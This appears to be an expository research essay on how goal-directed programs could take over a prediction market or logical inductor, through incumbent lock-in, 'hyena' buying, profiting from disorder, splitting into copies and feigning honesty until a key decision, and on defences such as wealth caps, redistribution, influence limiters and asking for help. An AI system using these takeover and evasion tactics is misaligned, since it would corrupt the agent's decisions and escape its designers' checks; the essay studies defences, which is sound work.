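The theory covers only the immediate reward of each decision. If a plan needs ten actions and is rewarded only after the last, a rival could ruin it by slightly outbidding the planner for the fifth action. Oesterheld and colleagues mention combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on combinations of items, as a way to optimise across decisions. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, working with Sam Eisenstat, considered what might happen if bidders could buy a series of actions and the rewards that follow for a lump sum. It is hard to decide whether a later bidder should be able to force the owner of such a contract to sell.

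If owners can refuse, a bidder that starts out rich can keep everyone else out. Suppose it has $200, and no other bidder has more than $20. It pays $21 for control of the next 1,000 decisions and earns 50 cents from each, ending with $679. A newcomer that could earn a dollar from each decision would gain from paying several hundred dollars for the next contract, but it has only $20. The incumbent can win again with a bid of $21, and the agent keeps getting half the reward it could have had. Loans or pooled bids might help the newcomer, but someone would have to recognise its ability before it had a chance to show it.

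An incumbent that seeks only money might sell control to a better planner for a share of the proceeds, but a goal-directed one might refuse any offer because it sought money in order to gain control.

Forced sales prevent this kind of lock-in but create what Gietelink Oldenziel calls the hyena problem. Suppose that after an action on day one, someone tosses a fair coin on day two, and the reward arrives on day three. It is 15 after heads and 5 after tails, so a fair price for the contract is

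0.5 · 15 + 0.5 · 5 = 10.

A sensible bidder pays 10. A second bidder, the hyena, waits for the coin toss and takes the contract for slightly more than 10 if it lands heads, but does nothing if it lands tails. The first bidder therefore gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, and so loses an average of 2.5 on a fairly priced contract. The hyena gains the same amount without helping to choose the action.

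Offering 7.5 at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the hyena needs to pay only slightly more than 7.5 after heads. If the first bidder pays x, it gets back an average of about (x + 5)/2, which is less than x whenever x is above 5. So the most it can safely pay is 5, the worst possible reward. The agent would then prefer a different action with a guaranteed reward of 6, even though this action's average reward is 10.

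The loss depends on how the forced sale works. If several bidders see that the coin landed heads and compete for the contract, they will push the price towards 15, and the original owner will receive a fair price. The owner could also set conditions in advance, such as a minimum price of 15 after heads and 5 after tails. But a plan that depends on 20 coin tosses has over a million possible outcomes, and the owner would need a sensible price for each one that might attract a buyer. A good planner would also have to be good at forecasting many details that don't affect its choice of action.

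Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that a separate prediction market might supply these forecasts. That market would need to reward accurate forecasts only when they matter for the agent's decisions. But if its payments depend too closely on the chosen actions, it will again lack evidence about actions the agent never tries.

### Traders that vote on values

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a model that combines a prediction market, an auction for actions and an election for values. The same traders can take part in all three. They earn money by predicting the agent's future sensory experiences, and by choosing actions that bring reward or increase the value the agent expects in the future. They spend it on control of the agent for a number of steps, on votes about which actions to reward and which states of the world to value, and on computing time. Traders that do similar calculations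 can save money by merging. Ngo calls the model messy and offers it as a starting point.

Goal-directed traders are a normal part of this model, because the agent gets its values from the votes of traders that have earned money. This makes a takeover harder to define. If a trader predicts well, becomes rich and gains more influence over the agent's values, the model is working as intended. The clearer danger is that a trader could use its power over rewards and actions to stay rich after it stops being useful.

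One commenter expected that, by default, a rich trader would vote to reward something it finds very easy, collect the reward and use the money to keep the rule in place. Ngo replied that people sometimes do something similar, such as joining a cult and then looking for evidence that it is right. Ngo therefore wanted the model to make this outcome unlikely rather than impossible.

Ngo also argued that other traders would bid for the easy reward. If every trader can press a lever that brings a dollar, they will bid the price of pressing it up to nearly a dollar. The rich trader then makes almost no profit unless it rewards something only it can do, which Ngo thought would be much harder to arrange.

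The bidding would slow the trader's growth but might not end its control. The commenter pointed out that a trader with most of the money could keep buying the same easy task. If it pays a dollar and receives a dollar, it loses only what it spends on votes and computing time. At 5 cents a day, $100 would last 2,000 days, but other traders could overtake it sooner if they made money from predictions.

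A reward that only one trader can collect may also be easier to create than Ngo suggests. The trader could choose a secret string, calculate its hash and vote to reward any action that outputs a string with that hash. Anyone could check the answer, but finding it without knowing the secret would be impractical. A rival could still learn the secret by running a copy of the trader's program, so this works best if the trader can hide its calculations or make repeating them require a lot of computation.

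Ngo's other suggestion was to give votes diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number. If one trader spends $81 and 19 others spend $1 each, the rich trader gets 9 votes and the others get 19 in total, so 81 percent of the money buys only 32 percent of the votes. The commenter agreed that this would help and accepted that good new ideas would take longer to gain influence.

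This protection fails if the rich trader can split itself up. It would have 81 votes against 19 if it became 81 traders with a dollar each, and it could move money to these copies by deliberately losing bets to them. The rule also discourages the mergers that are supposed to save computing time, because two traders with a dollar each have two votes separately but only about 1.4 together. Quadratic voting would need a way to detect which traders are acting as one, and programs are much easier to copy than human voters.

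Ngo added that rivals could still earn money by predicting the agent's observations. A rich trader might cut off this income by making the observations completely predictable, for example by keeping the agent in a dark room. Ngo expected the other traders to outvote it unless it already had a large share of the wealth. That defence is reasonable, but it offers little help once one trader dominates. The commenter thought that only forced exploration, or something like giving money to other traders at random, would really solve the problem.

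### Profiting from disorder

Another commenter raised the opposite possibility. If traders can control the agent and also profit from predicting what it observes, their best strategy may be to create disorder that only they can predict.

Suppose a trader has $10 and the others have $90. The trader pays 80 cents for control of an action, then uses a secret rule to choose between two equally worthless results. The others give each result a 50 percent chance. If the trader bets its remaining $9.20 on the result it has chosen, the Kelly price is about 55 cents, and it ends up with $16.84. It has gained nearly $7 by wasting an action that someone else would have used to earn 80 cents. If it had started with $1, it would have had 20 cents left to bet and would have lost about 60 cents overall. The strategy therefore favours traders that are already fairly rich.

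Competition in the auction does little to prevent this, because honest traders bid according to the reward an action brings, while the disruptive trader's profit from betting grows with its wealth. Honest traders can protect themselves by refusing to bet on anything a rival controls, or by treating a sudden price change as evidence that someone knows the result. Either response leaves less money for the disruptive trader to win, but also reduces the reward for genuine private knowledge.

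Another comment suggested that programs could trade such knowledge directly. People struggle to sell information because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. A program that wanted to buy information could let a copy of itself inspect it and name a price, then delete the copy if there was no deal. This might help honest knowledge spread before its owner became rich, although the same commenter warned that information could be more valuable to those who already have a lot of it, and that a monopoly might follow. Trading information also wouldn't remove the incentive to create disorder, because the trader with the secret rule could profit by selling it instead of betting on it. The other traders would pay up to the amount they expected to lose without it.

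## Which limits on programs or wealth would prevent a takeover?

Forced exploration and random gifts of money change the market's rules without requiring anyone to identify the traders' goals. Designers could also restrict which programs may trade, how much wealth each may hold, or how far that wealth can move a belief. Most such rules also apply to honest traders, so they reduce the market's ability to learn.

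### Lowering the time limit

One option is to admit only faster programs, but the polynomial limit is fairly arbitrary, and a theorem about slower traders shows that the exact limit matters little. If a logical inductor's prices are read only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth reading on day 2^(2^n), the readings form a sequence that satisfies the logical induction criterion for every exponential-time trader. Such a trader needs at most c · 2^(n^c) steps to produce its nth order, for some constant c.

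The proof turns a slow trader into a fast one that rarely trades. If an exponential-time trader exploited the readings, a second trader could copy its nth order on day 2^(2^n) and do nothing on other days. The day number eventually exceeds the number of steps the order takes, because 2^n outgrows n^c. (If c is 10, this happens at the 59th reading.) The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time relative to the day number. Its holdings don't change between readings, and the set of plausible worlds only shrinks, so its possible losses stay limited. The second trader would then exploit the full market, which is impossible.

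Traders can get around other runtime limits in the same way, by trading less often. Suppose designers allow only linear-time traders, which get about n steps on day n. A trader that needs n³ steps for its nth order can place that order on day n³. It then makes 100 trades in the first million days instead of a million.

A lower limit on running time delays agents that have to evolve inside a simulated world. The civilisation that takes 10^30 generations to arise in the Game of Life could first affect a cubic-time trader on about day 10^30, but a linear-time trader only on about day 4 · 10^90. The lower limit doesn't cause this delay for a goal-directed trader that someone writes directly, because that trader can plan with a crude model that takes few steps. It also makes honest traders that need n³ steps trade less often, so the market may no longer learn the patterns they trade on in time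 for each day's prices.

Raising the limit doesn't help someone who consults the market every day either. The theorem has no converse, because prices can be excellent on the rare days when someone reads them and not even converge on the days in between.

Designers could instead admit only a fixed list of programs that they have checked. This would keep dangerous programs out if the checks were reliable, but a long honest record proves very little about a program's later behaviour, as the Busy Beaver example showed. The market would also lose its main attraction, because nothing would make it learn a pattern that none of the approved programs could use.

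### Charging for running time

A gentler rule lets slow programs in but gives them less weight. In one simple version, a program p that takes t(p) steps has weight

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p),

so each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of code.

Taylor considers a penalty of this sort in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, as a response to "zoos". Aliens who want to influence a prediction about a person in a sealed room could build real planets that resemble Earth and interfere with what the people there write, instead of simulating the room. A predictor then can't dismiss the aliens' version on the grounds that simulated people aren't real. But a program that computes a zoo has to compute the large universe around it, while an honest program has to compute only the room.

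If the zoo takes 10^30 steps and the room takes 10^12, the penalty is about 100 bits for the zoo and 40 for the room. The 60-bit difference is substantial, but smaller than the 266 bits that agents might save by not having to single out one atom in the observable universe.

Taylor doesn't expect the penalty to work, because short, fast programs could reason about zoos abstractly without computing them. The reader who doubted this also couldn't see how an Earth under alien control could have more weight than an Earth without it, unless a great many possible zoos added up. Neither compared actual programs, so the dispute remains open for the universal prior. It matters less for a market, because the penalty barely affects a trader with a goal in its own code.

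The penalty also does little harm when it falls on honest traders. By the limit on log loss, halving a trader's starting wealth adds at most 0.69 nats to the market's total loss relative to that trader. For an honest trader that needs a million times as many steps as its rivals, the penalty therefore adds up to 13.8 nats. However, a goal-directed trader with the same running time faces no larger a penalty.

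Charging rent every day would have a larger effect. Suppose an honest trader pays 1 percent of its wealth per day for computing time, and a goal-directed trader with the same forecasts pays 1.1 percent because it also spends time planning. The goal-directed trader's wealth would then halve relative to the honest trader's about every 686 days, whereas without rent both would keep their shares forever. However, the goal-directed trader could avoid most of the extra rent by planning only one day in a thousand, and rent would also reduce the wealth of honest traders that have to calculate for years before they can place a bet.

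Taylor reports a more drastic idea from Christiano, who thinks that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A network shares weights when it uses the same learned numbers in many places. A large enough convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights all over an image, can simulate the Game of Life, because every cell follows the same rule. Running a grid of a million cells for a thousand generations takes a billion updates. With sharing, the network has to learn the rule only once. Without it, training has to set the numbers for each update separately, so extra computation requires far more training and a simulated civilisation is out of reach.

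This is an informal judgement, and Taylor presents it as a starting point for studying networks that do share weights. Traders built from networks without weight sharing would have trouble with any task that repeats a step many times. A short program can calculate the digits of pi for as long as it runs, but a network without sharing would need new weights for every additional step. It couldn't apply a method from short calculations to long ones, which is much of what a logical inductor is supposed to learn to do.

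### A cap on each program's wealth

Instead of judging programs, designers could prevent any of them from becoming dominant. Suppose no program in a Kelly market may hold more than 10 percent of the wealth. If one trader is certain of a true sentence and everyone else puts the chance at 50 percent, the price is at most

0.1 · 1.0 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55.

Even if the trader has been right a thousand times in a row, the cap holds the price at 55 cents. The market loses about 0.6 nats on every such sentence, so its total loss grows without limit. Without the cap, the trader would soon have nearly all the wealth and the losses would stop.

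The cap doesn't stop a goal-directed program either. Adding a line that does nothing produces a different program with the same behaviour, and the list of traders contains endless such variants. Ten of them can hold 10 percent each and together set any price. Labelling ten variants takes about four bits, so if starting wealth halves with each added bit, each variant starts with a sixteenth of the original's money. At the rate in the 61-round example, the variants make up the difference in about 12 rounds.

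Honest programs have variants too, so in a market of all programs the cap mostly delays everyone and constrains only a trader that happens to have no copies. To make the cap effective, designers would have to recognise copies. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, and a copy could place an occasional one-cent bet to look different. Designers could apply the cap to any group of programs that place similar bets, but this would also group honest programs that discover the same truth independently. The better the evidence for a sentence, the more honest programs the rule would treat as one trader.

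### Redistributing wealth

A tax could keep past winners from becoming too powerful. Suppose a Kelly market with 100 traders collects 1 percent of everyone's wealth after each round and divides it equally. Every trader then starts each round with at least a ten-thousandth of the total wealth. A trader that forecasts 90 percent for events that happen 90 percent of the time can therefore catch up in about 41 rounds with a rival that forecasts 60 percent, however long the rival has been winning. This is useful when a trader has grown rich on a pattern that no longer holds.

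The tax makes prices slightly but permanently less accurate. If one trader is always certain and right while the others stay at 50 percent, the tax leaves the others with about 2 percent of the wealth. The price then settles near 99 cents, and the market loses about 0.01 nats per sentence.

The larger problem with redistribution is that it also gives money back to a goal-directed trader that has lost everything on a false bet. If the trader stays out of the market, it recovers half of an equal share in about 69 rounds. Thirty such traders with a common goal would drift back towards 30 percent of the wealth between attacks, enough to move a price by up to 30 cents. Without the tax, their losses would be permanent, but an incumbent would find it easier to stay in control.

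The tax revenue is also hard to divide. Equal shares favour whichever program has the most copies, and are impossible if the list of programs is infinite. Dividing the revenue in proportion to starting wealth avoids this, but gives a reliable income to a goal-directed program near the top of the list.

### Money for newcomers

In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the hundredth trader starts with 2^(−99) dollars, so it would need about 300 rounds to overtake a rich rival in the earlier example. Giving every newcomer a dollar would fix this, but the proof that the prices form a logical inductor would no longer work. That proof limits one trader's gains by the total the others can lose, and the total has no limit if a trader with a new dollar arrives every day. Each day, forever, a new variant of a goal-directed program could waste its dollar on a false price.

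Smaller subsidies can avoid this. If the kth trader starts with 1/k² dollars, all the traders together start with about $1.64, so the proof still works. The hundredth trader starts with a hundredth of a cent and can overtake a rival with a dollar in about 41 rounds instead of 300. This helps the market learn and has little downside. But it speeds up honest and goal-directed newcomers equally, so it mainly shortens the time an old trader can stay influential because of outdated success.

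Newcomers could also be paid for bets they would have won before they arrived. A program that would have doubled its money on each of 20 old sentences would start with about a million times as much as it otherwise would, whether it contained a good theory or just the 20 answers. If each extra bit of code halves a program's starting wealth, the penalty for storing 20 yes-or-no answers cancels the gain, so only a program that predicts the answers with less code benefits. Designers who can't measure program length accurately would have to discount old successes in some cruder way.

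Using old prices to calculate a newcomer's profits also overstates what it would have earned, because its orders would have moved those prices. A thousand variants could each be credited with the profit from the same underpriced share, though only one could have earned it. To calculate these profits correctly, the designers would have to rerun the whole market with the newcomers in it.

### Influence that a good record earns

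A limit on influence can start low and rise as a program proves useful. Resnick and Sami introduced an algorithm of this kind in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They designed it for websites that recommend books, films or articles based on users' ratings. A seller can create many fake accounts to praise its products, and people could already buy votes on the news site Digg through a side market.

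The Influence Limiter takes ratings in order and records how much each one changes the prediction of whether a target user will like an item. When the target rates the item, the algorithm checks whether each change improved or worsened the prediction. It limits the worst-case harm from a rater's next rating to the rater's total past contribution plus a small constant, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage across all items. This limit holds whatever proportion of the other raters are honest.

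A simplified example shows how quickly an honest rater gains influence. Suppose damage is the increase in squared error, c is 1 and n is 1,000, so a new rater starts with a credit of 0.001. If the prediction for an item is 50 percent, the rater can raise it only to about 50.1 percent. If the target likes the item, the rater's credit roughly doubles. After 11 correct ratings of such items, the rater can move a prediction from 50 to 100 percent. Guarding against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would require about ten more correct ratings.

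This matches the general result of Resnick and Sami, who prove that the information the algorithm discards from each honest rater grows only with log(n/c). They also prove that any algorithm with the same protection must discard about that much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system with this protection has to ignore every rater.

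A market of all programs contains unlimited copies, but it avoids the impossibility result by giving programs unequal starting wealth, so that all of them together start with only two dollars even though the list never ends. A logical inductor built with TradingFirm therefore already contains a kind of influence limiter. The drawback is that programs far down the list have to trade well for longer before they gain influence.

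It also shares the limiter's main weakness. A rater with 11 correct ratings has a credit of about 0.79 and can use nearly all of it on one false rating. The guarantee still holds, because the earlier ratings did as much good as the false one did harm. In a market, the false rating could correspond to the price the dam's operator reads on the night of the flood. A fixed limit on how much any rater can change a single item would protect better against this, but it would also permanently hold back the best raters, as the cap on wealth does.

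Resnick and Sami also point out that their definition of damage covers only the immediate change in a prediction, so it leaves out later predictions that a false rating distorts by misleading the algorithm. This is a bigger risk for a recommender than for an ordinary market, since attackers can often calculate how the recommender will react. Traders that contain the market's code may be able to do the same. The limiter also has to learn eventually whether the target liked the item, so it can't charge anyone for distorting the price of a sentence that never settles or a conditional contract that the market cancels.

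### Rewarding experts with influence

If programs want influence, perhaps a market could get honest forecasts by using influence as the reward. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who care about how much weight an algorithm gives them. After each event, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a number that depends on the expert's forecast and the outcome. Reporting its true belief maximises an expert's expected weight if and only if that number follows a proper scoring rule. This remains true if a group of experts colludes to maximise its combined weight, which is unusual in problems of this sort.

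Whether experts report honestly depends on how the algorithm reduces their weights. Suppose it reduces them in proportion to the gap between forecast and outcome. An expert who thinks an event has a 49 percent chance then does best by reporting zero. If another expert is certain the event will happen, the algorithm receives a zero and a one and has to break a tie, although the experts' true beliefs clearly favour the event. If the reduction were proportional to the squared gap, both would report honestly. When experts are selfish and loss is measured by the unsquared gap, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural algorithm can make its average loss approach that of the best expert.

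Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. Under this assumption, the standard algorithm fails even when it scores experts by the squared gap. If an expert believes 50 percent and at least two others report zero, the expert gains by reporting more than 50 percent. The others lose weight if the event happens, so each point the expert earns in that case adds more to its share.

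Their remedy treats weight as money that experts bet against each other. If expert i has share πᵢ and loss ℓᵢ, its next share is

πᵢ · (1 − η · (ℓᵢ − average loss)),

where the average is weighted by share and η is a small number. Honest reporting maximises an expert's expected share in the next round. With K experts and T rounds, the right choice of η keeps the algorithm's total loss within 2√(T ln K) of the best expert's. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 526, or 0.05 per round.

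The rule doesn't quite ensure honesty from experts who look further ahead than one round, although they gained very little by lying in the cases that Freeman and colleagues examined. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved this problem with lotteries. Before each choice, the algorithm runs a new lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round. The algorithm then follows the expert with the fewest points. A forecast affects only the lotteries for its own round, so an expert improves its chances of being followed at every later date by reporting its true belief.

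With this stronger guarantee, the algorithm's total loss can exceed the best expert's by an amount that grows roughly as √(TN), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of experts. For 1,000 experts, that is about 12 times the smaller bound of √(T ln N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no method that ensures fully honest reporting can do much better, but they haven't proved it. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a compromise, a standard algorithm that keeps the smaller bound and under which forward-looking experts never gain by reporting more than about 1/√T away from their beliefs.

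Keeping experts honest also adds more loss when the method sees fewer forecasts. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) examines a version of Freeman and colleagues' method that consults only one expert per round. The excess loss of this version can grow as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 if the loss grew as the square root of T. A market that could run only one program a day would face this problem.

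### Why paying in influence doesn't stop a takeover

A market of all programs breaks several assumptions behind these theorems. One is that the number of experts is finite, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm adds an entry every day. After T days there are T entries, so √(TN) equals T, and a bound that large allows the worst possible forecast every day. Freeman and colleagues' proof, however, can be adapted to an infinite list. If the best expert starts with a share w instead of 1/K, ln(1/w) replaces ln K.

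Komiyama and colleagues also assume that an expert's beliefs about different rounds are independent, but mathematical sentences often depend on one another. A trader that expects one proof to settle a hundred sentences doesn't have independent beliefs about them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its honesty.

These rules depend most on the assumption that experts want influence for its own sake. A goal-directed trader wants influence so it can change a price or a decision. While it is building up influence, the rules give it good reason to forecast honestly, but it would probably have done so anyway at that stage. Once the important decision arrives, it has no reason to protect its share of influence.

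An expert can lose less by lying under these rules than in the Kelly market. In the example with 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.026. Suppose a goal-directed expert has 30 percent of the weight, everyone believes a sentence is 99 percent likely, and the algorithm reports the weighted average. By forecasting zero, the expert lowers the average from 99 to 69 percent. When the sentence proves true, the expert loses less than 2 percent of its weight, so it could do this more than 30 times before its weight halved. In the $100 Kelly market, one distortion of about this size cost a trader 98 percent of its money. A small η limits how much weight an expert loses for each error, which protects manipulators as well as good experts who have a run of bad luck.

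### Asking for help when the best models disagree

All the rules so far let a rich program outvote a poorer one. Commenters on Taylor's post preferred a learner that acts cautiously whenever its hypotheses conflict, and compared this to methods that decline to answer when unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed such a method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for a program that imitates a person and can ask that person to take over.

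The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator and a weight for each, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the models from highest weight to lowest and selects every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

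Suppose one top model gives "left" 70 percent and "right" 30, while another gives them 40 and 60. The imitator goes left with probability 40 percent, goes right with probability 30 percent, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30 percent of the time. If the true model gives a dangerous action no chance, the imitator never takes that action on its own. A malign model that gives the action a high probability can only make the imitator ask the demonstrator, even if that model has almost all the weight.

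The malign model also loses weight with each question if it predicts the demonstrator badly. Suppose α is 10^(−8) and the malign model starts with a million times the weight of the true model, but gives the demonstrator's actual choices half the probability that the true model gives them. It would drop out of the top models after about 47 questions. A malign model could avoid this by predicting perfectly until the important decision, but its false prediction at that point would again lead only to a question, a protection that budgets and scoring rules don't provide.

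Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among the top ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Questions become rarer over time. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and the imitator has A possible actions, the expected total of θₜ³ over all time is at most

A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

This limit is about 6 · 10^31 when there are two actions, the true model starts with weight w = 2^(−20), and α = w/100. If α stays at w/100, each extra bit in the true model makes the limit about 16 times larger.

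The method did much better in a small simulation. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. This shows that the method can work with few questions, but the simulation had no malign models, so it didn't test resistance to manipulation.

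Another theorem shows that a disaster that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the true model remains among the top ones. But the guarantee for the imitator is much weaker. When the demonstrator's probability of causing a disaster is already tiny, squaring that probability lowers the upper limit on the imitator's probability by only a factor of about eight.

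### Could a market ask for help?

A market could use the same idea by acting on a price only when all its wealthiest traders agree. In the problem of 5 and 10, the rich trader favours 5 and an honest trader favours 10. Because they disagree, the agent would ask someone who understands the payoffs. That person would choose 10, and the contracts on 10 would then pay out. Unlike epsilon exploration, this method tests an option only when a competent person chooses it.

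The theorems require one of the models to be exactly right about the demonstrator. In a market, knowledge may be spread over thousands of traders, each of which bets on only a few patterns. None of them is the true model, and a trader that doesn't bet on a question can't disagree with a false price. Designers would have to combine the traders' partial forecasts into complete ones before they could compare them. They would also have to set α below the true model's starting weight without knowing which model that is. If they set α too high, the honest forecast can drop out of the top group, and agreement within the group is then little evidence that the answer is right.

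Someone must also be able to answer the questions. For a bridge calculation, the designers can run the full computation before the engineer decides, as long as questions are rare. But nobody can answer a question about a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved.

Other researchers have tried to do without a list of models that contains the truth. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that sees a series of inputs and may ask a mentor what to do. The chance of getting through safely is the product of the chances at each step, so the agent can't make up for a bad mistake later. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

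The paper then gives two conditions under which the agent can do better. First, the mentor's behaviour must come from a class simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Second, applying the mentor's advice to a similar situation must lose at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. Under these conditions, both the rate of questions and the total extra risk approach zero over time.

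*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards where some actions have permanent effects. An untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting ruin, and without help an agent has no safe way to find out which. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its questions become rarer. But learning can be very slow when a situation has many features. The guaranteed bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. With ten features, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth could take 10^22 times as many steps.

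The class of all fast programs fails the learnability condition. For any finite list of questions and any pattern of answers, some fast program stores those answers in a table, so no number of past answers rules out every wrong prediction of the next one. In mathematics, the similarity of two questions is also a poor guide to their answers. "The 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" and "the 87,654th digit of pi is odd" are almost identical, but knowing whether one is true doesn't help with the other. If no fast method can predict the digits, an agent that needs every answer to be right has to ask about each one.
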